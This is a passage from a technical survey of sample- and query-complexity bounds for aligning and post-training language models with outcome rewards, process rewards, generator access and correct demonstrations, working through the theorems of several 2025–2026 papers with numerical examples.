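Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) return to an outside reward in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. For each of T training prompts, their learner receives k responses drawn from the base model, each marked correct or incorrect. For a new prompt, it receives k fresh, unmarked responses and must select a correct one with probability 1 − ε over the draw of the prompt and its responses. The base model stays fixed, and they assume its success rate is at least α on essentially every prompt.

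All k responses to a test prompt are wrong with probability at most (1 − α)^k, and k = (1/α)·ln(1/ε) responses are enough to reduce this to ε. For α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5 × 4.605 ≈ 23.03, so 24 responses are enough. (The formula is slightly loose, and the exact minimum is 21.) Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the formula's result to 35, so a target ten times stricter requires only 11 more responses per prompt.

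The learner also has to recognise the correct response among the 24. How hard this is depends on the reward class, the set of reward functions that could be the true one. Hanneke and colleagues measure this difficulty with the alignment dimension, the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs of responses, each attached to a prompt. The class shatters the pairs if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, it contains a reward function that accepts all the chosen responses and rejects the other response in each pair.

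The earlier example has 1,000 independent inputs with ten candidates each, exactly one of which is correct. Its alignment dimension is 1,000 because each input contributes one pair. Two separate pairs on the same input would need two correct responses. If the inputs instead fall into 20 groups, and all inputs in a group share an answer, the dimension is 20.

They prove that a reward class is learnable in this setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Learnable means that for every α, ε and confidence level, some finite k and T are enough, whatever the distribution of prompts.

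The alignment dimension can be small even if the reward function is impossible to learn. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A is always correct, and B is correct on an arbitrary subset of prompts. No finite sample shows whether B is correct on an unseen prompt. But the learner can select A whenever it appears and B otherwise. This requires no scored responses, so the dimension is 0. A learner that first fits a reward function to the verdicts can fail, because a function that accepts B on every new prompt also fits the data, and a learner maximising that function may select B even when only A is correct.

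### From comparisons to a tournament

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite dimension is enough by learning to compare two responses instead of judging each one:

1. For each training prompt, the learner picks two of the k responses at random. It keeps the pair if exactly one of them is correct.
2. It trains a comparator on these pairs to predict which response is the correct one.
3. For a new prompt, the comparator judges every pair among the k responses. The winner of each comparison gets a point, and the learner selects a response with the most points.

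The comparator only has to be right on mixed pairs, which contain one correct and one wrong response. If there are G correct and B wrong responses, with at least one correct, each correct response beats all B wrong ones, so it has at least B points. A wrong response can only beat other wrong ones, so it has at most B − 1 points and can't win.

The proof allows a failure probability of ε/2 for sets with no correct response and ε/2 for mistakes by the comparator. The first part raises k from 24 to 27 in the example. With 27 responses there are 351 pairs, and any of them could be a mixed pair that the comparator gets wrong. The proof therefore requires an error of at most 0.005/351, or about one in 70,000, on a random pair. This is where the k² in the bound comes from:

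**T ≈ k²·(d + log(1/δ))/ε,**

up to logarithmic factors, where δ is the chance that training fails. For k = 27, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the confidence term and constants, this is about 730,000 prompts. The protocol scores all 27 responses to each, so Q is about 20 million.

The training procedure uses only two of those 27 verdicts. It picks the two responses before checking whether they are correct, so a learner that scored just those two would have the same guarantee with about 1.5 million queries. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a learner needs k scored responses per training prompt. The k responses matter when the learner answers a new prompt, and nobody scores them at that point.

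The lower bound is much weaker. If d exceeds 4T·k², there is a reward function and distribution with α = 1/2 for which the learner fails on at least an eighth of prompts, with probability at least 2/7. The training data contain T·k responses, so they reveal the answers to at most T·k pairs. With so few pairs revealed, all k test responses come from unrevealed pairs at least three quarters of the time, and the learner's selection is then no better than random.

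This only shows that T must be at least d/(4k²), a lower bound that doesn't depend on ε and falls as k grows, whereas the upper bound rises with k. At k = 27 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 200 million. The finite-sample results therefore determine which classes are learnable, but not how Q or T must grow with α or ε. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the best possible rates and which classes are learnable from one scored response per training prompt. They conjecture that the alignment dimension also determines learnability in that setting.

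### What fixed queries leave out

Huang and colleagues' adaptive framework lets the learner move draws from easy prompts to hard ones, whereas Hanneke and colleagues' framework requires it to take k verdicts on every training prompt. Hanneke and colleagues' assumption about α partly hides this disadvantage, because it rules out the rare, very hard prompts on which an adaptive learner saves the most draws. The assumption also means that the hardest prompt determines k for all of them. If most prompts have a success rate of one half but a few have 0.001, the formula for k gives about 4,600 responses to every prompt at ε = 0.01.

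When all prompts are equally hard, stopping early matters less. With α = 0.2 on every prompt, a random pair is mixed 32 percent of the time. Scoring all 27 responses and using one random pair takes about 84 queries per mixed pair, while scoring only that pair takes 6.25. A learner that scores one response at a time until it has both a correct and a wrong one needs 5.25. Most of the saving comes from not scoring responses the learner won't use. Stopping as soon as the learner has a mixed pair reduces queries by only another 16 percent, but it also cuts the sample cost by about two thirds, because every prompt then supplies a mixed pair.

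## Bounds for post-training with outcome rewards, 2026

In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a learner that receives outside rewards, as Hanneke and colleagues' learner does, but can decide after each reward whether to request another on the same input. They bound T and Q separately, so their results show how far extra queries can replace extra inputs.

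### The model and the margin

A response is a sequence of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. At each position, the model computes a score for every possible next token. The score is the inner product w·φ, where w is a weight vector and φ is a feature vector that depends on the prompt, the tokens so far and the candidate token. The probability of a token is then

**e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all k tokens).**

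This has the form of a language model's last layer. Training changes only w and leaves φ fixed, whereas in a real model it also changes the earlier layers that compute φ.

Each input has exactly one correct response. The outcome reward is 1 if the learner's response matches it in every token, and 0 otherwise.

The margin condition requires a weight vector w* of length 1 that scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token whenever all the preceding tokens are correct. Feature vectors have length at most 1. The condition does not restrict scores after a mistake, so it is easier to satisfy than a condition on whole responses.

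With γ = 0.1, w* may make the correct token only 1.1 times as likely as each alternative. Confident predictions need a longer vector in the same direction. If the vector has length R, the correct token is at least e^(Rγ) times as likely as any other, and the whole response is correct with probability at least 1 − N·k·e^(−Rγ). For N = 20, k = 10 and an error of 1 percent, R has to be about 99. In general, R is 1/γ times a logarithm, and the factor 1/γ² in all the bounds below comes from R².

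### The likelihood quantile

The base model's success rate α differs between inputs. The likelihood quantile is the success rate that remains once the learner gives up on the worst inputs:

LQ(ε) is the largest α such that at most a fraction ε of inputs have a success rate of α or less (strictly, the supremum of such α).

In the earlier example of 900 inputs with a success rate of one half and 100 with a success rate of one in a thousand, LQ(0.1) is 0.5 because the learner may ignore all the hard inputs. For any smaller ε, LQ is 0.001. A learner that has to succeed on slightly more than 90 percent of inputs therefore needs a search 500 times as long on the hardest input it can't ignore.

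Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient C is an average of 1/α, so a single input that the base model never solves makes C infinite. LQ(ε) stays positive as long as such inputs make up less than a share ε of all inputs. If C is finite and α is the probability of the correct response, Markov's inequality gives LQ(ε) ≥ ε/C.

### One query per input

Policy gradient methods sample a response, obtain its reward and raise the response's probability in proportion to the reward. The simplest version makes no change when the reward is 0, so it learns only from correct responses. Each correct response gives it the same information as a labelled example.

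Suppose first that the learner has one response scored on each input. Half the time it draws the response from the base model, and otherwise it picks one uniformly at random. The bound on T follows in three steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. Suppose the learner finds a correct response to which its current model gives a probability below one half. The update then moves the weights towards a good weight vector, and the squared distance between the two falls by at least about 0.1. This distance starts at about 1/γ², so the learner can make only about 1/γ² such corrections. Smaller errors cause smaller corrections, and all the errors on inputs where it finds the correct response add up to about 1/γ².
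2. If the learner finds the correct response with probability at least α on every input, it learns from at least a share α of them. The errors over all inputs then add up to at most about 1/(αγ²).
3. The average error over T inputs is 1/(αγ²T), which reaches ε when T is 1/(αγ²ε).

Some inputs have a success rate below LQ(ε), so the second step fails for them, but they make up at most a share ε. The proof reserves most of the permitted error for these inputs. At ε = 0.01, it allows 0.78 percent for inputs that the learner may never solve and 0.22 percent for errors on the rest. The result is

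**T = Q ≈ 1/(LQ(ε)·γ²·ε).**

Random guessing produces any given response with probability k^(−N), so 1/LQ in this formula never has to exceed k^N, even if the base model is useless. For N = 1 and a learner without a base model, the same argument gives about k/γ² mistakes, which matches the limit Daniely and Helbertal found for linear classifiers. Their algorithm needed too much computation to run. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's algorithm needs only one gradient step per round, which settles a question open since 2019.

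The bound depends on the number of tokens N only through logarithms. With a constant step size, T would be N times as large, because the gradient for a long response can have a norm N times as large. The learner avoids this by dividing each step by the norm of the gradient.

### Checking first and searching after a mistake

The one-query learner wastes most of its inputs. At a success rate of 0.001, it learns nothing from 999 of every 1,000. If it can make several queries on an input, it can keep searching until it finds a correct response:

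1. The learner draws one response from its current model and has it scored.
2. If the response is correct, the learner reinforces it and moves on to the next input.
3. If it is wrong, the learner draws up to m more responses, one at a time, and stops at the first correct one. Half of these draws come from the base model and half are random.
4. If the search succeeds, the learner reinforces the response it found. If all m draws fail, it leaves the model unchanged.

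The cap m is 1/LQ(ε). On an input with a success rate of at least LQ(ε), the search succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 percent. This constant replaces α in the earlier argument, so 1/(γ²ε) inputs are enough.

The current model's mistakes determine how often the learner searches. On inputs that it can learn, there are about 1/γ² mistakes in the whole run. On the remaining share of at most ε, it may fail every time, which adds up to εT = 1/γ² more. The number of searches is therefore of order 1/γ², and each takes at most 1/LQ(ε) queries. Adding one check for every input gives

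**T ≈ 1/(γ²ε), with Q ≈ (1/LQ(ε) + 1/ε)/γ².**

For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and LQ(ε) = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner observes 10,000 inputs and makes 110,000 queries. It uses 10,000 queries to check one response on each input. The other 100,000 go to searches on about 100 inputs, each taking up to 1,000 queries, so 1 percent of the inputs account for 91 percent of the queries. With one query per input, the learner needs 10 million of each to reach the same goal.

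Most of the saving in queries comes from having the learner check its own answer before searching. A learner that skipped this check and searched on every input could also use up to 10 million queries, although it would need only 10,000 inputs.

These figures are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting a budget. For N = 20 and k = 10, the bound on the error after 10,000 inputs is more than 3,000 times the 1 percent used here when the proof's constants and logarithms are included.

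How Q grows with the required fraction depends on the inputs where the base model does worst. If LQ stays at 0.001, going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 raises Q only from 110,000 to 200,000, because the searches take the same number of queries and only the number of checks increases. But LQ usually falls as ε shrinks. The table again uses a margin of 0.1 and the distribution in which a share √q of prompts have a success rate below q, so LQ(ε) = ε².

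| ε | LQ(ε) | Inputs, check and search | Queries, check and search | Inputs and queries, one per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.01 million | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 100.1 million | 100 billion |

Each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies the number of inputs by 10 and the number of queries by almost 100. The scored fraction is 1 in every row, but the average number of queries per input rises from 11 to about 1,000.

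The learner has to know roughly what LQ(ε) is to set the cap. Measuring it directly would take more than the 110,000 queries of the whole run, because finding out whether the worst 1 percent of inputs have a success rate near 0.001 would require thousands of draws on each of several hundred inputs. The learner can instead train with a small cap, test the model on fresh inputs, and retrain with double the cap until the error is low enough. The last run then uses about as many queries for searches as all the earlier runs together, although each run also repeats the checks.

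### What the lower bounds prove

For learners limited to one query per input, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a lower bound of 1/(LQ(ε)·γ²·ε), up to logarithmic factors. Therefore, no algorithm with this limit could close the gap between 10 million and 110,000 queries.

Their lower bound for learners with several queries uses inputs that have nothing in common. Each input has its own features, so a reward on one gives no information about another. The margin limits how many such inputs can exist. The vector w* has length 1, and each token that the learner has to find out separately takes up γ² of its squared length. There is room for about 1/γ² separate tokens, or 99 for γ = 0.1 after one direction that all inputs share. The construction divides them among three kinds of inputs:

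- Common inputs have 1/α equally likely candidate responses.
- Rare inputs, with a total probability of 4ε, have only two candidates.
- A last kind, whose total probability the construction can set freely, has all k^N responses as candidates.

With k = 10 and α = 0.001, a common input has three unknown tokens, and there is room for eight such inputs. Searching through 1,000 candidates takes about 500 queries on average, so solving all eight inputs takes about 4,000. In the published proof, each input takes nearly 1,000 queries, which is correct if the learner fixes its number of queries in advance. A learner that stops at the first success needs half as many, but the bound is still of order 1/(LQ(ε)·γ²), up to logarithms.

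The bound on T comes from the rare inputs. The learner guesses wrong half the time on any rare input it hasn't observed, so it needs to see enough of them. This takes at least 1/(32γ²ε) inputs, or about 310 when γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

The upper and lower bounds on Q can differ greatly when success rates change abruptly. At ε = 0.01, the upper bound uses the 0.78 percent quantile and the lower bound uses the 1.22 percent quantile. If the base model always fails on exactly 1 percent of inputs, the upper bound grows exponentially with N while the lower bound stays small, so the theorems don't determine Q.

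### Whether every input needs a reward

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu write that both of their counts are optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem proves this for T and for the search part of Q, but neither the theorem nor the appendix proves it for the 1/(γ²ε) queries that the learner uses for checks.

The paper's construction can't supply the missing part because it has at most about 1/γ² distinct inputs, and a learner that remembers which inputs it has solved can skip them when they recur. In the example with γ = 0.1, if the inputs with k^N candidates are too rare to matter, this learner finishes after about 4,050 queries at any ε (4,000 for the common inputs and one for each of the 48 rare ones). As in the earlier construction with rare inputs, only the number of inputs it observes grows like 1/ε.

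A different construction does show that the checks are necessary. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and A is correct on all but a few exceptional inputs. Response A has the same feature vector on every input, while B has a separate one for each input. To satisfy the margin condition, w* must have a weight of γ on A's vector and 2γ on B's vector for each exception. With s exceptions, the squared length of w* is γ² + 4γ²s, which must be at most 1. For γ = 0.1, there can be up to 24 exceptions, and they can be any of the inputs, however many inputs there are.

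Suppose the correct answer is A on all but 24 of 1,200 equally likely inputs, and B on those 24, which are chosen at random. A learner that always answers A is wrong on 2 percent of inputs. To reduce this to 1 percent, it has to find 12 of the exceptions, which takes about 580 queries on as many different inputs, even if it has the full list of inputs from the start. With 24 exceptions among 12,000 inputs, reaching 0.1 percent takes about 5,800 queries. The base model can give A and B a probability of one half each in these examples, so its success rate isn't the obstacle.

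In general, this construction requires about 1/(16γ²ε) queries. It is Dasgupta's problem of rare positives with 24 positives instead of one. The claim of optimality is therefore correct, although the published proof establishes only part of it. In the worst case, a learner that observes no more inputs than it needs must score a fixed share of them, up to logarithmic factors.

The construction needs a separate feature for every input, so the number of features has to grow like 1/(γ²ε). If the number of features D is fixed and there are two possible responses, A and B, the margin eventually makes further queries unnecessary, because two inputs get the same answer if the difference between the features of A and B is nearly the same for both. With γ = 0.1, the learner has to query at most 21^D inputs, whatever the value of ε. This bound already exceeds 10^13 at D = 10, so it has little practical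 use for models with many features.

### The base-model barrier

Longer responses raise the query cost by lowering the base model's success rate. If the base model gets each token right with probability 0.95, given that the previous ones are right, its success rate is 0.6 percent on a response of 100 tokens and 0.0035 percent on one of 200. The average search then takes about 170 queries for the shorter response and 28,500 for the longer one.

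On some inputs, the base model may be no better than random guessing. Its success rate is then about k^(−N), and a search takes on the order of k^N queries. With k = 10 and N = 20, that is 10^20 queries. If such inputs make up clearly more than a share ε of all inputs, the lower bound on Q also grows exponentially with N, so any algorithm that uses only outcome rewards needs exponentially many queries. A learned reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the learner would still have to search exponentially many responses to find one that the reward model accepts.

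Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu then ask how good a base model has to be before outcome rewards can improve it. They train the base model on n labelled examples with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example. Its average error is about 1/(γ²n), regardless of the length of the response. With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the error is about 1 percent.

For the same base model, the lower bound on LQ(ε) is 1 − 1/(nγ²ε), ignoring constants and logarithms. This guarantees a success rate of at least one half on 98 percent of inputs, but guarantees nothing for the worst 1 percent. Post-training to an average error well below 1 percent may therefore take exponentially many queries, although the learner could reach 0.1 percent with 90,000 more labelled examples. In this worst case, a base model trained on enough labelled data for the search to need few queries already has an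 error close to the target.

Choosing a different pre-training algorithm doesn't remove the barrier in general. For any such algorithm, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu construct inputs whose correct response is either a row of 1s or a row of 2s. The features place every other token halfway between 1 and 2. A model can make one row likely only by pushing the other's probability below k^(−N). On an unseen input, it picks the wrong row half the time, so the success rate is at most k^(−N) on about a 1/(32γ²n) share of inputs.

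A learner that noticed the pattern in this example would try both rows and find the answer within two queries, so the example alone doesn't make the search long. The exponential number of queries comes from the separate construction in which every response is possible. For a base model trained on labelled examples from the same distribution, that construction proves the barrier only for n up to about 1/(Nγ²ε), because each of its inputs uses N of the available tokens. When n is larger than this but below the 1/(γ²ε) examples that are enough to reach ε without rewards, the two theorems don't determine whether post-training can succeed with few queries.

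In practice, developers often sample only from the model they are training, without a separate source of random guesses. In this setting, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that the trained model reaches a success rate of 1 − ε with a probability, over the choice of input and the randomness of training, close to the base model's average success rate. If that average is 60 percent, the probability is just under 60 percent. The guarantee depends only on the average, so it is the same whether the base model always solves 60 percent of inputs or solves every input 60 percent of the time, but the second model should be much easier to improve. The number of inputs the guarantee requires also grows like N/γ⁴, which they expect a better analysis to reduce.

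### From average error to individual inputs

All these bounds concern the average probability of a wrong response. For a success rate of 99 percent on 99 percent of inputs, the learner needs an average error of 0.0001, by the Markov step. With γ = 0.1 and LQ fixed at 0.001, this takes a million inputs and 1.1 million queries.

If the trained model picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, it answers correctly whenever it gives the correct response a probability above one half. An average error of 0.005 is therefore enough for it to answer correctly every time on 99 percent of inputs. The learner reaches this error after observing 20,000 inputs and making 120,000 queries.

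The difference is larger if LQ decreases as ε decreases. With LQ(ε) = ε², an average error of 0.005 requires about 4 million queries and an average error of 0.0001 requires about 10 billion. Once a learner returns the most probable response, raising the quality level above one half requires no more queries in this model, but raising the required fraction does, because the learner then has to solve inputs on which the base model is weaker.

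This depends on each input having a single correct response. If three responses are correct and the model gives each with probability 0.3, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, but no response has a probability above one half.

### Experiments on synthetic tasks and mathematics

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the barrier on an artificial task with 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The inputs clustered around 32 centres. They first trained a base model on labelled examples for 1,000 steps of 256 examples each. At four of the 32 centres, its success rate was still below 10^(−12). They then ran policy gradient with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps, with 1,024 fresh inputs per step.

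The success rate at those four centres stayed at zero, and the average error stopped falling. Training made progress at centres where the base model had a higher success rate. The success rate at the four centres rose with process rewards, which score partial responses.

The failure was predictable. About 500,000 of the 4.1 million inputs came from around the four centres. If the learner drew one response to each of these at a success rate below 10^(−12), it had less than a one in a million chance of seeing even one reward. The experiment illustrates the barrier clearly, but it doesn't test the two formulas for Q, because it sampled from the current model throughout and didn't use the check-and-search algorithm.

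Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared the language model Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version. Each model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 64 times. At larger values of ε, the post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile. Below a certain ε, both models had an estimated quantile of zero, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that post-training hadn't enabled the model to solve problems the base model couldn't.

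Sixty-four attempts are too few to support that reading. A model with a 1 percent success rate on a problem has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts, yet a search on such a problem takes only 100 queries on average. The estimate therefore can't distinguish problems that a search can solve in few queries from problems that are practically impossible. The sampling settings also excluded unlikely tokens, which can reduce a small success rate to zero. The comparison is between two finished models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

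### What the assumptions exclude

A survey of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), describes this kind of result as applying to "stylized autoregressive settings". It leaves open when yes-or-no rewards are statistically sufficient and when a learner needs richer supervision.

The assumption of a single correct response fits multiple-choice questions better than programs or proofs, which can have many correct responses. When there are many, a search ends sooner because the learner can stop at any of them. But the argument for 1/γ² corrections no longer applies, because successive rewards on similar inputs can move the weights towards different responses.

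The margin condition requires that some weight vector be right on every input. If the best one is wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the learner keeps making mistakes at about that rate however long it trains, and each mistake starts a new search. Over 10,000 inputs, that means about 500 searches, or up to 500,000 queries if each search is capped at 1,000. The total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, T. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu list this case and noisy responses as open problems.

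Reward errors do the most damage during a search. Suppose the base model's success rate is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of incorrect responses. The checker then accepts about ten incorrect responses for every correct one, so a search that stops at the first accepted response ends on an incorrect one about 91 percent of the time, and the learner reinforces it as if it were correct. If the model's success rate were 90 percent, only about 0.1 percent of the responses the same checker accepts would be incorrect.

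## Feedback that replaces outcome rewards, 2025 and 2026

When the base model is weak, learning from outcome rewards can require an exponentially long search. Other kinds of feedback can shorten or eliminate this search, but they have drawbacks and rely on additional assumptions.

### Process rewards

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyse an oracle that scores partial responses. It accepts one if every token so far matches the correct response. As before, the learner first checks one response from its current model. If that response is wrong, it searches one token at a time:

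1. It starts from an empty response. It draws a first token, half the time from the base model and half the time at random, and queries it.
2. If the oracle rejects the token, the learner draws another for the same position. If the oracle accepts it, the learner keeps it and moves on to the next position.
3. After m failed draws at one position, the learner gives up on that position. It reinforces only the tokens before the first mistake.

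Each draw is correct with probability at least 1/(2k). With m = 2k(ln N + 1), the learner misses any given token with probability at most 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718, so it finds all N tokens at least 63 percent of the time. As with outcome rewards, it needs only about 1/γ² searches in the whole run. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

**T ≈ 1/(γ²ε), with Q ≈ (Nk + 1/ε)/γ².**

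With outcome rewards, the term Nk becomes k^N when the base model is no better than chance. For N = 6, k = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the learner makes 16,000 queries with process rewards and about 100 million with outcome rewards. It observes 10,000 inputs in both cases. The difference comes from about 100 searches, each of which takes about 60 draws when the learner finds the six tokens one after another, and about a million when it has to find one correct response among a million. A query about a partial response is a question about a set of responses, because a "no" rules out every response that begins the same way. In this respect it is like the questions about sets of labels that Hutton and colleagues study.

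A better base model reduces the number of queries further. The factor k becomes 1/p, where p is the lowest probability that the base model gives to any correct next token, on all but a fraction of about ε of inputs. In the earlier example of a base model that gets each token right with probability 0.95, finding a 200-token response takes an average of 28,500 queries with outcome rewards and about 210 with process rewards.

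On easy inputs, process rewards can take more queries than outcome rewards, because a token-level search needs at least N queries while an outcome search can succeed with its first. For N = 6 and equally hard tokens, the outcome search needs fewer queries when the base model's success rate is above about 12 percent.

Labelled examples can remove the factor k, under an extra condition on the features. With 10,000 labelled examples, the 16,000 queries in the example fall to about 10,600. But Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that the combination saves nothing overall, because supervised training on those 10,000 examples with a better step size would reach the same 1 percent error without any rewards.

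Process rewards therefore lower Q and leave T unchanged, but each query requires a harder judgment from the oracle. The theorem assumes a single correct response and an oracle that never misjudges a partial one. A test suite can check a finished program, but it usually can't show whether the first half of a program could still lead to a working one.

### Averaging over possible endings

Without such an oracle, the learner can estimate the value of a partial response by completing it many times and averaging the outcome rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* gives rates for this kind of feedback. The reward for a response is a sum over infinitely many levels. Level i contributes about i^(−v), for some v above 1, and the learner can see its contribution only after getting the earlier levels right. In each round, the learner receives one of M prompts at random and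 chooses a partial response. The oracle returns the average reward over random completions, plus noise. This counts as one query per round, so Q equals T.

The rate follows from a short calculation:

1. At level i, the learner has to detect a difference of about i^(−v), which takes about i^(2v) noisy queries per prompt.
2. Getting through the first H levels takes about H^(2v+1) queries per prompt.
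3. The levels beyond H are worth about H^(−(v−1)) in total, which is how far the learner's reward falls short of the best possible.

Expressed in terms of the number of queries, this gives

**shortfall ≈ (Q/M)^(−(v − 1)/(2v + 1)).**

For a fixed number of prompts, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With v = 2, ten levels take about 100,000 queries per prompt, and halving the shortfall takes 32 times as many. The rate is better if training penalises departures from the base model, because levels worth less than the penalty no longer matter. In a simple case with one-dimensional responses and a reward with bounded slope, the shortfall eventually falls like Q^(−2/3), so halving it takes only 2.8 times as many queries.

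These rates also require the learner to draw responses from the model it is training. If it always draws from the base model, which here chooses at random, the shortfall without a penalty falls only like (log(Q/M))^(−(v−1)), even if the rewards have no noise. With v = 2, halving the shortfall requires roughly squaring the number of queries per prompt. The rate is this slow because a random response reaches level H with a probability that shrinks exponentially in H, so the learner rarely sees the deeper levels. Scoring partial responses therefore helps little if the learner can't generate ones with correct early steps.

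### Starting the generator from a chosen prefix

The token-level search also requires a generator that can continue any partial response, or prefix, the learner gives it. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* shows how much this access helps when the reward covers only the finished response.

The paper's construction has one hard prompt. Suppose the correct response has 21 tokens from a vocabulary of ten. The learner knows the first ten tokens but not the next ten, and the last token is one of two known options. That leaves 20 billion possible responses, only one of which earns a reward. As long as all tokens so far are correct, the base model gives the correct next token a probability of 25 percent and each alternative 8.3 percent. After any mistake, all ten tokens are equally likely. The base model provides no information about the last token.

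A learner that can choose the prefix starts with the ten known tokens. At each position, it samples the next token repeatedly and adds the most frequent one to the prefix. By the paper's formula, 540 samples per position are enough to find all ten unknown tokens with 95 percent confidence. Two candidates remain, and one reward query shows which is correct. In total, the learner uses one reward query and about 5,400 generator calls, each for a single token.

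If every call must start a new response, the generator produces all ten known tokens only about once in a million attempts. The paper proves that a learner with few reward queries then needs at least about 700,000 complete responses to have a two-thirds chance of finding a near-optimal policy. Without the generator, it would need about 13 billion reward queries. If the known part has 20 tokens instead of ten, a learner that can continue a partial response needs ten more calls, but one that must start over each time needs at least about 730 billion responses.

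Seeing the model's probabilities for every token along the sampled responses doesn't help the learner, because they give no information about prefixes the model hasn't reached. If the learner can submit any complete response and get its exact probability, it can find the ten unknown tokens with about 100 such queries. Seeing only the most likely next token can be useless even at a prefix the learner chooses, because in another of the paper's constructions that token is the same at every prefix.

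Choosing the prefix therefore lowers Q by using many generator calls, if the base model favours the correct token at each step. Where it doesn't, the learner still needs rewards. For example, if the base model favoured none of the ten possible tokens at each of the last three steps, 1,000 candidates would remain, and finding the right one could take 999 reward queries.

### Correct examples without rewards

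If a person writes a correct response, the learner doesn't have to search for one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that sees one correct response to each of T inputs and never receives a reward. An input can have many correct responses, and the learner has to produce only one. The learner is given a finite class R of reward functions that contains the true one.

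Language models usually learn from examples by maximum likelihood, which makes the demonstrated responses as probable as possible. This method can fail when an input has several acceptable responses. Suppose there is one input with 20 possible responses, and the demonstrator always gives the same one. The true reward function accepts this response and ten others. A second function accepts it and the nine responses that the true function rejects. A learner that models the demonstrator as choosing at random among the acceptable responses will choose the second function, because that function gives the demonstrated response a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. If the learner then answers at random from the second function's list, it is right only 10 percent of the time, however many examples it sees.

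Joshi and colleagues use a weighted vote instead:

1. Every reward function starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each input, the learner chooses the response that has the greatest total weight of functions accepting it.
3. It then sees the demonstration and discards every function that rejects it.
4. It doubles the weight of each remaining function that rejects the learner's own response.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of functions, even though it never finds out whether its response was correct. Step 3 removes the functions that accept the learner's response and reject the demonstration. Step 4 adds weight to the functions that do the opposite. The weight added is at most the weight removed, because the learner's response had the greatest total weight, so the total over all functions never exceeds |R|. The true function is never removed, and its weight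 doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes 2^M is at most |R|.

For a million reward functions, that is at most 19 mistakes. A simple majority vote, without the doubling, can make almost half a million. When inputs come from a fixed distribution, the weighted vote needs about

**T ≈ log|R|/ε demonstrations, with Q = 0.**

For a million functions and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 2,000, ignoring constants and the confidence level. Unlike the bounds for rewards, it doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or the base model's success rate. But each input takes more work, because somebody has to write a complete, correct response.

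The finite-class assumption is demanding for large models. A reward model with a million 32-bit parameters has log₂|R| of up to 32 million, so the bound can reach 3.2 billion demonstrations at ε = 0.01. For text, choosing the response with the greatest total weight also means searching all possible texts.

### Imperfect demonstrators and several answers

When demonstrators make mistakes, the learner's goal is to come within ε of their average reward. Let s be the difference between the best possible average reward and the demonstrator's. The bound of Joshi and colleagues becomes

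**T ≈ log|R|/ε + s·log|R|/ε².**

Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that the 1/ε² term is unavoidable in general. In their example, an input has two possible responses, and the demonstrator chooses the correct one with probability 1/2 + 2ε, or 52 percent for ε = 0.01. To match the demonstrator, the learner must learn which response the demonstrator chooses more often, which takes about 1/ε² demonstrations.

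A learner that may give two answers can return both. Chakraborty and Ma show that allowing multiple answers removes the 1/ε² term in general. If the learner returns j ≥ 2 answers and is scored on the best one, log|R|/(ε·log j) demonstrations are enough, ignoring constants and the confidence term, however poor the demonstrator is. The table gives the approximate number of demonstrations for a million reward functions, with the same simplifications.

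| ε | Perfect demonstrator, one answer | Demonstrator with s = 0.1, one answer | Any demonstrator, two answers | Any demonstrator, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 2.02 million | 20,000 | 4,000 |

With the theorem's constants, 95 percent confidence and ε = 0.01, the two figures for several answers are about 7,000 and 2,200. The gain from 32 answers can disappear if the learner must match the demonstrator under every reward function in the class at once. The number of demonstrations then still grows like 1/ε, but for small ε, more answers no longer reduce it.

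The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of several answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. Somebody also has to pick out the best answer, which can take up to j − 1 verdicts for every input after training if exactly one of the j answers is correct. Allowing several answers therefore reduces the number of demonstrations but can require queries again each time someone uses the model.

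### Letting a checker choose the demonstrations

A learner with a cheap checker doesn't need a demonstration for every input. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, study a teacher who writes out the full reasoning for a prompt and a checker that looks only at the final answer. If the teacher demonstrates every prompt, the learner needs about d/ε prompts and as many demonstrations, where d measures the complexity of the models it could learn. If the checker helps select the prompts, the bounds are, up to logarithmic factors,

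**d demonstrations, d/ε prompts and d/ε calls to the checker.**

The method is a form of boosting, which combines many moderately accurate models into a very accurate one:

1. The learner has the checker judge its existing models' answers to new prompts.
2. It selects prompts with a probability that depends on how many models were right. It favours those where one more correct model is most likely to change the final vote.
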